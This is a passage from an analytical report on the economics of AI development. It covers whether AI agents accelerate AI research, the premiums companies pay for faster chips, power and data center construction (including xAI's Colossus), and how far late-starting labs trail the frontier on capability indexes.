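| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

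At a tenfold yearly gain, 9 percent a point would be enough. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold productivity gain is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Over 16 points that is 2 to 4 percent a point, which is too little in every row. Research spending is also growing faster than the calculation assumes, which lowers the return to research and raises the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

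The loop is probably getting stronger, because better models help researchers more than earlier ones did. Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't rule out that it will soon sustain itself.

### Will AI labor flatten the time-cost curve?

AI agents could remove much of the cost of training newcomers and competing for scarce staff. Every copy starts with the same knowledge, and a company that needs more copies can rent more chips without raising anyone's salary. The agents' judgment is also improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison of decisions about AI research in which Anthropic's model Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for models from 2025, according to Anthropic. If agents could do all the work, a company might double its research effort for little more than twice the monthly cost.

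The agents would still need experiments, which run on the same chips as the agents do. Suppose a company uses a fifth of its chips to run AI researchers, as Greenblatt and Lifland assume, and the rest for experiments. Doubling the number of AI researchers leaves a quarter less computing for experiments. Waiting for results also slows faster thinkers more. For a researcher who thinks 50 times as fast as a person, a one-day experiment is like a 50-day wait. Greenblatt and Lifland expect better algorithms to greatly reduce the computing that experiments need by then, but Cunningham and colleagues cite some evidence suggesting that many improvements work best, or only, on very large models.

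Agents may also speed up only part of the work. If a model's training has two stages that cost the same and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total cost falls by 45 percent. Even if that stage became free, the total would fall by only half. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary gain like this a growth spurt.

Judgment about what to try is the other likely limit. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, people had made the training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements. According to The Decoder, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that each 1 percent of speedup took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, and that most of the time went into ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models budgets of up to $10,000 to improve the faster version, and they contributed little. *An Apple-Picking Model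 of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that picks the low apples. In that model, a company that adds more agents will make the easy improvements sooner but still need people for the hard ones.

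## What companies pay to get data centers sooner

A company that wants to run more agents and experiments at once needs more chips, and a building, cooling and electricity for them. AI companies have been buying all of these in a hurry. Epoch AI (2025) estimated that total investment in AI data centers could pass $300 billion by the end of 2025, about 1 percent of American output. Apollo took 0.8 percent at its peak, and the Manhattan Project took 0.4 percent.

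Most of this money pays for the data centers themselves, and companies rarely publish how much of it is extra paid for speed. For some items, analysts' estimates can be used to compare the price of getting them sooner with the ordinary price.

### Chips

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips on silicon discs called wafers. Customers can pay for a "super hot run", in which TSMC processes their wafers before other customers'. In May 2023 the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES reported that Nvidia's rush orders had almost filled one family of TSMC's production lines. In July 2024 it reported that Chinese customers were willing to pay 40 percent more for such runs. Zuhair, in *TSMC's Chip Demand Is So Gigantic That Customers Are Willing to Pay*, describes a later JPMorgan analysis that put the premium at up to 100 percent.

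Even doubling the price of wafers would add little to the cost of a data center. The research firm Bernstein estimates in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* that chip factories receive about $1 billion to $1.2 billion for each gigawatt of capacity (about the output of a nuclear power plant), or 3 to 4 percent of the total cost. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, puts a data center's revenue at $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt. Opening five or six weeks sooner would therefore bring in enough revenue to cover the increase.

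Computing power that is ready to use carries a much larger premium. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and run. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) presents a financial model of data centers, built for the Carnegie Endowment, a policy institute, that uses short-term rental prices from May 2026. SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on chips and data centers, gives the highest price in *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*.

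| One gigawatt for one year | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cost of owning and running the site | $8.5 billion |
| Revenue, by Cleanview's estimate | $10–12 billion |
| Rent at short-term prices | About $24 billion |
| Top price for large capacity available soon | $50 billion |

These figures are not strictly comparable, because some count only the power that reaches the computing equipment and others count power for the whole site. The last figure is a maximum, and a buyer who pays it spends almost six times what the capacity costs to own and run. SemiAnalysis argues that the purchase is profitable anyway, because OpenAI and Anthropic could each earn more than $100 billion a year from a gigawatt by selling access to their models.

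### Electricity without the grid

A large data center usually waits to connect to the public grid while the grid operator studies its effect on power flows and builds any upgrades. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite waits of one to three years in most of the United States and up to seven in Northern Virginia. Many companies avoid the wait by installing gas generators beside the building. In a sample of 20 American projects, sites that relied mainly on their own power took an average of 13 months from the start of construction to first operation, while sites that relied on the grid took 25. For future projects, Phillips-Robins and colleagues assumed 18 months with on-site power and 30 with grid power because queues have lengthened.

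On-site electricity usually costs more per kilowatt-hour than grid power, since the owner has to maintain the generators and keep spares. But generators cost little compared with chips. In the Carnegie model, doubling the price of turbines lowers the value of a 100-megawatt site by $168 million, while opening three months late lowers it by $178 million.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of the time-cost elasticity. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, a 100-megawatt site costs about $3.8 billion, including chips. Suppose the turbines cost $170 million and the owner pays twice the grid price for electricity for two years, which adds about $130 million. The total cost rises by 8 percent and the site opens in 18 months instead of 30, so the elasticity is about 0.15. Speeding up costs much less here than in Graves's industrial projects because the owner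 avoids a queue instead of making people work faster.

The largest companies now build data centers with on-site power. SemiAnalysis (2026) reports that Microsoft had signed contracts for more than five gigawatts of on-site power in 2026. Google, which had been the most reluctant to use on-site gas, is installing 930 megawatts of turbines at one site and 900 megawatts of fuel cells in Wyoming. Fuel cells make electricity from gas without burning it. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, they pollute less than turbines and are often quicker to install, but few companies use them because they are expensive.

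### Places in the queue

A developer usually can't pay for a better place in the grid queue. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) describes most American queues as first come, first served and almost free to join, so developers file speculative requests or request connections in several places for one project. TBPN Digest's *SemiAnalysis on the AI power crisis* (2026) estimates that requests from AI companies total about 1,000 gigawatts. It compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, because each company's extra requests slow the queue for everyone.

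Grid operators have responded by raising deposits and requiring proof that developers have land. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite industry insiders who say that two-thirds of data center requests disappear when developers have to pay. A deposit can shorten the wait for real projects, but it isn't a speed premium, because every developer pays it and nobody gets ahead by paying. Works in Progress proposes auctioning places in a faster queue. The winning bids would show directly what an earlier connection is worth.

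A developer can also connect to the grid sooner by accepting less reliable access. Texas connects power plants before it has finished upgrading the grid if they agree to cut their output when lines are overloaded. Projects there connect in two to three years, compared with five to seven elsewhere in the country. Data centers could similarly agree to use less power at peak times, but CSIS's *Power Access for AI* notes that large customers have no established way to earn anything by doing so.

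### Tents and overtime

Meta put up large tents to house chips at Prometheus, its data center in Ohio. neonvagabond.xyz's *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* reports that satellite images showed all five structures built, while Meta expected to finish the site within a year. Temporary buildings save construction time but may be less reliable. SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring, reviewed 138 projects in *Data center construction trends 2025-2027*. It left Meta's fabric structures out of its typical build times, partly because they carry more operational risk. Meta had the fastest project in the review, with structures standing eight weeks after crews began clearing the land, but its 11 projects took longer on average than the industry's.

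Builders seldom disclose what they pay to speed up construction, but the possible effect on total cost can be estimated. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of server power costs $44 billion, of which $14 billion goes to everything except computing hardware. If building faster raised all of those other costs by 20 percent, the site would cost about 6 percent more.

Overtime is one source of such a premium. American employers generally have to pay hourly workers time and a half beyond 40 hours a week. A crew that works 60 hours a week instead of 40 finishes the job in a third less time but receives 70 hours' pay each week, so each hour of work costs 17 percent more. The elasticity of labor cost is then about 0.4, and higher if tired workers accomplish less per hour. Companies that build at the same time can also bid up the pay of electricians and engineers.

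### Colossus in 122 days

Colossus, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, is the best-known case of hurried construction in AI. Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, built it to train its Grok models. On September 2, 2024, Musk announced that 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips had come online there that weekend, and said, "From start to finish, it was done in 122 days" (Fortune, 2024).

It is unclear when that count starts. Counting back 122 days gives early May, but Fortune reported that xAI did not select the Memphis site until June. The count also covers a cluster and its building, but not a finished power supply. NVIDIA said training began 19 days after the first rack of chips arrived.

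xAI saved time by starting with an existing building and by overlapping steps that builders usually take in order. It installed chips before the site had a full grid connection, and it ran gas turbines before the county had issued an air permit. According to Works in Progress, the site could reportedly draw only eight megawatts from the grid at first. The first phase needed about 150, so the grid could have powered only about one chip in 20.

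xAI installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines to make up the difference. *The Fab*, an online book, reports that the local utility finished a dedicated substation in early 2025 and that the Tennessee Valley Authority, which supplies the region's electricity, agreed to provide up to 150 megawatts. A company that had waited for the substation would have started at full power at least four months later than xAI did.

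The turbines also affected people living nearby. Wikipedia's *Colossus (supercomputer)* cites an estimate, based on the manufacturer's data, that they emitted 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides, which form smog. At a public hearing in April 2025, which the xAI official in charge of the site did not attend, residents with chronic respiratory problems complained about the air.

The county issued a permit for 15 turbines in the summer of 2025. By then, according to *The Fab*, xAI had doubled the number of turbines and moved a second group across the state line into Mississippi. Latitude Media's *How xAI set the tone for speed to power in 2025* calls Colossus the industry's benchmark for speed, "albeit at a steep environmental cost".

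Phillips-Robins and colleagues doubt that Colossus is representative, because xAI ran turbines without formal permits. A time-cost curve based on xAI's spending would leave out the pollution and the legal risk. A competitor that spent the same amount but waited for permits would have taken longer.

### Colossus 2 and its competitors

xAI used much the same approach for a larger site nearby. According to SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2*, the project began on March 7, 2025, when the company bought a warehouse of a million square feet and 100 acres of adjacent land. By August 22 satellite images showed 119 cooling units, enough for about 200 megawatts, or roughly 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. SemiAnalysis wrote that xAI had done in six months what took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months at their Stargate site in Abilene, Texas.

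The comparison probably makes xAI look faster than it was. A site can have cooling units in place before its chips are running, and SemiAnalysis could see neither a substation nor turbines on the property. Other build times depend just as much on which events are counted as the start and the end.

| Site | What the count covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus | xAI's own count, to the first 100,000 chips | 4 months |
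| Colossus 2 | Purchase of the site to 200 megawatts of cooling | 5.5 months |
| Stargate Abilene | Start of construction to first phase in operation | 13 to 16 months |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon and Anthropic) | Start of construction to nearly 500 megawatts | 18 months |
| Colt, Mumbai | Purchase of the land to first operation | 6 years |

Epoch AI uses the same definitions for every site, which makes its build times easier to compare. It starts the count when satellite images or permits show that work has begun, then records the first sign of operation and the point when the whole site can draw one gigawatt. For most buildings, it assumes that operation begins 150 days after the roof is finished. It infers power mainly from the size of the cooling equipment, and these estimates can be wrong by a factor of two.

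Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives times of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt. The shortest is xAI's own projection for Colossus 2. At the time, Epoch AI forecast when five sites would reach a gigawatt, and its later estimates show how those forecasts turned out. The last column assumes that a site's total power is 1.3 times its server power, the typical ratio.

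| Site | Forecast date for one gigawatt | Server power, November 2026 | Approximate total power |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 1,037 megawatts | 1.3 gigawatts |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 1,246 megawatts | 1.6 gigawatts |
| Microsoft, near Atlanta | March 2026 | 636 megawatts | 0.8 gigawatts |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | 676 megawatts | 0.9 gigawatts |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | 824 megawatts | 1.1 gigawatts |

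Two of the five still appeared to be short of a gigawatt at least six months after their forecast dates, though Epoch AI had expected Microsoft's site to reach only about a gigawatt. Meta's tents did not keep Prometheus on schedule. Epoch AI now ranks Colossus 2 as the largest AI data center in the world. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts of server power, behind New Carlisle. That estimate rose by 300 megawatts within a month. Because the estimates move in steps, none of the dates is exact.

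### What six months are worth

The site in the Carnegie model draws 100 megawatts, of which about 87 reach the computing equipment. Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs $8.5 million a year to own and run per megawatt of computing equipment, or about $740 million a year for this site. Electricity accounts for about $66 million of that if the site draws full power all year at 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, so doubling the price of electricity would raise the total by about 9 percent.

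The site holds roughly 39,000 GB200 chips. If the owner rents them out 70 percent of the time at $10 an hour each, it earns nearly $200 million a month. Opening six months late loses about $1.2 billion in revenue, but buying the chips six months later avoids about $370 million in costs, so the net loss is about $830 million. If paying double for electricity for two years let the owner open six months sooner, it would spend $130 million to gain $830 million.

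Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate a smaller loss of $353 million for a six-month delay. Their model deducts taxes and treats most of the income as postponed instead of lost. The higher figure assumes that the owner never recovers the six months of income. Income from chips falls between these two cases, because newer chips lower their rent every year, but the owner can replace them and keep using the building. Even the smaller loss would cover doubled electricity prices for more than five years.

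An AI developer may gain more than the rent, because extra computing power lets it improve its models sooner and win customers. The high cost of the chips is another reason to build quickly. Computing hardware accounts for 70 to 80 percent of the cost of building a data center, so a sponsor can pay heavily for power, labor or a temporary roof without adding much to the total.

The result depends on the rent.

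| Rent per chip-hour | Revenue in six months | Gain after six months of costs |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $1.2 billion | $830 million |
| $5 | $600 million | $230 million |
| $4 | $480 million | $110 million |
| $3 | $360 million | About zero |

At a rental price of $4 an hour, the gain from opening six months sooner no longer covers the $130 million for more expensive electricity. At about $3 the site only breaks even, so opening early gains nothing. Idle capacity has the same effect as a lower price, because renting out half the hours at $10 brings in as much as renting out all of them at $5.

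The $10 figure is close to the price of renting chips on demand. Customers who sign contracts for several years pay less. Cleanview's revenue estimate works out to roughly $4 to $5 per chip-hour, and at that price the extra spending on electricity brings only a modest gain or a small loss. The case for building quickly is therefore strong for a company that can sell capacity at on-demand prices, or would otherwise have to buy at those prices, and much weaker for one that rents out chips at ordinary prices.

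### What skeptics say about the premiums

A high price for early delivery may reflect a shortage more than the cost of working faster. When TSMC processes one customer's wafers first, its total output stays the same and another customer waits longer. TSMC's chief executive said the company's advanced capacity fell short of AI demand, according to Tom's Hardware. Fudzilla, citing JPMorgan, describes plans to convert older production lines, and expects the next phase of TSMC's Arizona factory to add its 10,000 wafers a month only in early 2027. Until new capacity arrives, the premium mostly determines who gets chips first. In gas power, by contrast, higher demand has brought in new suppliers. TBPN Digest reports that at least 12 manufacturers have won orders of more than 400 megawatts for American data centers.

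Many of the figures come from people with something to sell. Musk himself announced the 122-day figure. Kennedy repeated it in *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster*, a tour sponsored by Supermicro, which helped build the cluster. SemiAnalysis, Cleanview and SynMax sell data to investors and builders, who buy more of it during a boom. Where's Your Ed At's *Where are all the data centers* criticizes Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft for spending more than $800 billion in three years without disclosing how many data centers they have finished. Epoch AI's satellite estimates are a partial check. They confirm that Colossus 2 grew very quickly, but they don't show what xAI spent to build it that fast.

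Assets built in a hurry may also lose value sooner. Lovins (2025), an energy analyst, warned of an overbuild costing hundreds of billions of dollars. He recalled the American coal industry's badly wrong prediction in 1999 that information technology would need half the nation's electricity by 2020. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect their model site's monthly revenue to fall from nearly $200 million to possibly tens of millions before the owner replaces the chips. An owner who paid extra for an early start has to earn that money back in the first years.

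Colossus has held its value so far. Epoch AI, which tracks the largest data centers, lists Anthropic, a competitor of xAI, as the site's user, so another AI developer still wanted the capacity two years after the rush to open it. That demand may reflect the same shortage, however, and the site would be worth less if the shortage ended.

### Limits that money did not remove in 2026

In 2026, offering more money did not shorten some delays much. GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine makers, was sold out through 2028. Large transformers, which raise and lower voltage on the grid, took more than two years on average to arrive, and sometimes five. Buyers could turn to smaller generators, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that those were becoming scarcer too.

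Grid approvals were another limit. OODA Loop's *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* quotes a finding from late 2025 that developers in Texas were requesting tens of gigawatts of new connections every month, while just over one gigawatt had been approved in a year. In Ohio, the utility AEP paused all new data center connections because it could not keep up. *US Grid Constraints* (Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that by 2028 more than half of the data center capacity added each year will rely on on-site power.

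A company gains nothing by paying double for early wafers if it has no electricity for the finished chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that longer supply contracts could leave chips waiting in warehouses. The 100-megawatt site would hold about $2.6 billion of computing hardware. If the owner replaces that hardware every four years, each month it spends in a warehouse wastes about $54 million.

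## Can a late starter buy its way to the AI frontier?

A company with enough money can get chips, buildings and electricity sooner. It is less clear whether money can also buy the know-how to train a leading AI model, and a late starter's ability to catch up by spending depends on this.

### Assets that take time to build

The management scholars Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, argued that a company cannot buy some of its most valuable assets. It can hire staff, but it has to build its customers' trust and its research skill over years. In their example, an American asks a British lord how to grow a gorgeous lawn. The visitor thinks the soil, seed and watering will be easy, until the lord adds that he has to keep it up for five centuries.

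Dierickx and Cool compared an asset such as know-how to the water in a bathtub. Spending is the flow from the tap, which managers can change overnight, but the water level changes only gradually. Spending faster also wastes more, an effect they called time compression diseconomies. A company that spends twice as much a year on research for half as long ends up with less know-how than one that spreads the same money out.

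Suppose the know-how a company gains each year equals the square root of its yearly spending in millions of dollars. A leader that spends $100 million a year for four years gains 40 units. A newcomer that spends the same total in two years, at $200 million a year, gains only about 28. To reach 40 in two years, it would have to spend $800 million in total, twice as much as the leader. Halving the time doubles the total cost, so the time-cost curve has an elasticity of 1.

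In *The origins of time compression diseconomies* (2021), Srikanth, Anand and Stan found that British fertility clinics that accumulated experience faster had lower success rates, especially if they mainly treated complex cases. But Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida found time compression diseconomies in only 12 percent of oil and gas projects.

Jay Barney, whose theory Dierickx and Cool were criticizing, had argued that a company buying a resource on a market usually pays about what it is worth. He replied in *Asset Stocks and Sustained Competitive Advantage* (Barney, 1989) that their argument extended his theory rather than limiting it. His theory implies that a new AI company bidding for well-known researchers will pay them most of what they are worth to it.

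### Head starts and erosion

Dierickx and Cool described several other barriers to catching up. A company that already knows a lot is often better placed to make the next discovery, so a head start can grow. Building one asset can also depend on having another. For example, a manufacturer without a service network hears fewer suggestions from customers, which slows its research. Sometimes even the successful company doesn't know which of its practices mattered, so rivals can't copy them.

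A follower can also make a leader's asset less valuable by doing without it, as Canon did to Xerox's service network by designing copiers that needed little service. Know-how loses value as technology changes, which helps the follower too. Suppose each company loses half its existing know-how every year and gains 10 new units. A leader with 20 units stays at 20, while a newcomer with the same budget has 10 after one year, 15 after two and 17.5 after three. If know-how kept its value, the newcomer would stay 20 units behind.

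Dierickx and Cool concluded that a lead is extremely hard to keep when know-how erodes quickly and building it quickly is expensive, unless the leader's head start lets it replace lost know-how more cheaply than its rivals can.

### How the cost of haste protects a leader

Pacheco-de-Almeida and Zemsky (2006), in *The Timing of Resource Development and Sustainable Competitive Advantage*, modeled competing companies that develop the same technology. A leader is safe from imitation if copying would cost more than it earns. Otherwise, the cost of haste determines how long the follower takes. In a later version, *Some Like It Free*, the cost of finishing in time T is

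C = r × Z² / (e^(rT) − 1), with Z = K × (1 − d) × (1 − s)

Here r is the discount rate, K is the complexity of the technology, d is the company's skill at developing quickly, and s is the share of the know-how that a follower gets free from the leader, which is zero for the leader. Without discounting, the formula becomes Z²/T, which gives the same costs as the square-root example when Z is 40.

| Development time | Cost if the company copies nothing | Cost if it gets half the know-how free |
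|---|---|---|
| 4 years | $400 million | $100 million |
| 2 years | $800 million | $200 million |
| 1 year | $1,600 million | $400 million |

Free knowledge cuts the follower's cost by three quarters at any speed. With it, the follower can do in one year what took the leader four, for the same money. But no amount of spending makes copying instant, so the leader always has some time alone in the market.

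Pacheco-de-Almeida and Zemsky also found that a long lead doesn't always bring higher profits. A leader can gain by giving know-how away, because a rival that expects to copy may wait instead of developing its own version in parallel. Before the Pentium, for example, Intel shared its chip designs, and its rival AMD waited and imitated them. When Intel stopped sharing, AMD began parallel development, and Pacheco-de-Almeida and Zemsky think this reduced Intel's profits. Easy copying can also hurt the follower, because a leader that expects quick imitation has less reason to hurry, so the follower waits longer for something new to copy.

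### Testing the claim on AI companies

If Dierickx and Cool's argument holds for AI, a rich newcomer should improve quickly while it buys chips, hires staff and applies known methods, but then stay some distance behind the leaders even if it outspends them. If money can replace time, the gap should keep shrinking until it disappears.

The Epoch Capabilities Index allows a rough test. GPT-5 scores 150 on it, and Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The next table uses index scores up to early August 2026. The gap is the number of months since any company's model first scored at least as high.

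| Company | Model | Release | Score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok-2 | December 2024 | 130.8 | 3 |
| | Grok 3 | April 2025 | 139.1 | 4 |
| | Grok 4 | July 2025 | 146.9 | 3 |
| | Grok 4.20 | February 2026 | 152.1 | 3 |
| | Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 153.9 | 7 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 129.0 | 1 |
| | Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 133.0 | 7 |
| | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 152.6 | 5 |
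| | Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | 154.3 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 124.6 | 14 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 1 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 8 |
| | DeepSeek V4 Flash | July 2026 | 154.4 | 8 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 140.6 | 7 |
| | Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 6 |
| | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 4 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 127.5 | 3 |
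| | Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | 135.3 | 8 |
| | Mistral Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | 142.5 | 16 |

These gaps are approximate. Epoch AI's margin of error for Grok 4.5 allows a gap of five to eight months. The gaps also depend on the choice of date, since xAI announced Grok 3 in February 2025, two months before the release date in the table.

xAI started in 2023, raised about $12 billion in 2024 and built Colossus that year. It was three months behind by the end of 2024, and the gap was still three months in February 2026. More computing didn't close it. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, about 7.6 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored three points higher. Epoch AI calls both estimates speculative, but they would have to be wrong by a large factor to change the conclusion.

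Meta fell from one month behind the frontier to seven with Llama 4. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and hired its chief, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new laboratory. It also offered very high pay to recruit researchers from rivals. When the laboratory released Muse Spark ten months later, Llama 4's score was almost 19 months behind the frontier. Muse Spark cut that gap to five months, but Muse Spark 1.1, released three months later, was seven months behind.

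Meta may have moved closer to the frontier since then. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), which uses a different index, ranked Meta's newest model behind only two models, both from Anthropic.

Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with 4 × 10²⁴ operations, about a ninetieth of what xAI used for Grok 3, yet R1 scored slightly higher. DeepSeek's gap to the frontier fell from 14 months to one in less than nine months, then grew to eight. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, narrowed its gap over the following year, and in July 2026 its Kimi K3 was closer to the frontier than the latest models from xAI and Meta. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

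The French company Mistral started in the same year as xAI and raised €1.7 billion in September 2025 alone, but it fell steadily further behind the frontier. Having less money than xAI or Meta can't fully explain this, because DeepSeek and Moonshot did better with small training runs. Amazon could outspend almost any developer, but its Nova Pro model was 21 months behind when it came out in December 2024.

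### Why followers pay less

A follower knows that a result is possible and often roughly how the leader achieved it. In Scherer's model of parallel approaches, a follower can skip most of those that failed. It can also read published methods, download other companies' models and hire people who have done the work before. These advantages may be why Z.ai and MiniMax spent a larger share of their research computing on final training runs than OpenAI did, since they probably needed fewer experiments per released model.

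A follower also benefits from better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the cost of matching a given result falls roughly fourfold each year. At that rate, a company would pay about 63 percent of the original cost to match a result four months late, 44 percent after seven months, and 25 percent after a year.

A late starter can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. The answers serve as worked examples that it would otherwise have to find by trial and error or pay experts to write. At Opus 5.5's standard price of $20 per million output tokens, a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $40,000. The leading companies' terms generally forbid rivals from doing this, so followers have reason not to disclose how much they rely on it. A follower also can't start distilling a model until the leader releases it.

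Epoch AI's estimates show how little training computation a follower may need. Each row compares a model with a later one from another company.

| Earlier model | Later model | Time between | Later model's score | Later model's computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | 24 months | 11 points higher | One-sixth |
| Grok 4 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 months | 0.4 points lower | Less than a hundredth |
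| GPT-5 | Kimi K2.5 | 6 months | 1.8 points lower | One-eleventh |

Better algorithms alone would cut the computation by only 35 to 40 percent in five or six months, so they can't explain the last two rows. Copying may be the explanation, but xAI may also have used its chips inefficiently, or the estimates may be wrong. The figures cover only the training of the finished models and leave out the experiments, staff and failed runs that a follower still has to pay for.

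### How far behind open models are

Followers often release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or eight points. Its earlier estimate was three months and seven points.

The estimated lag in months depends on the method. At the long-run pace of 14 points a year, a gain of eight points takes almost seven months. On narrower tests, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026 and about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

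Public benchmarks can make followers look better than they are, because developers can train their models on similar questions. *How far behind are open models* compared public and private tests and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. On that basis, Epoch AI's four-month gap would be nearly eight months. The index also covers only released models, and a leader may already be using a better one internally.

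### What money has bought so far

Using money and borrowed methods, companies have repeatedly come within about three to eight months of the frontier in two years or less. Thinking Machines, founded in 2025, was nine months behind with its Inkling-Small model in July 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) also shows companies bunching together, with six having a model above 50 on its index by mid-July, up from two in early June.

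None of the late starters in the table has taken the lead. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to early August 2026, 18 models each set a new record on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI made 13 of them, Anthropic three and Google two. Anthropic was also a late starter. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and it set its first record about three years later, in February 2024.

This fits Dierickx and Cool's distinction between a particular technology and the ability to do research. Followers have copied the technology behind models about half a year old, but they haven't bought the ability to set the next record. The evidence is thin because it covers only a handful of companies, which share published methods and staff. Leaders also keep spending, so a follower could stay behind because it spends too little on research, even if time itself is no barrier. Comparing the computation used to train each company's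 models doesn't settle this, because it leaves out experiments.

Closing the last few months of the gap is expensive, even if time is no barrier. In July 2026 xAI and Meta were each eight to nine points behind the best model. To close an eight-point gap in a year, a company would have to gain 22 points while the leaders gained 14, which means progressing 57 percent faster. With a parallelization exponent of 0.5, that would take about 2.5 times the leaders' research effort. It would take 1.9 times their effort with an exponent of 0.7, and 4.5 times with an exponent of 0.3.
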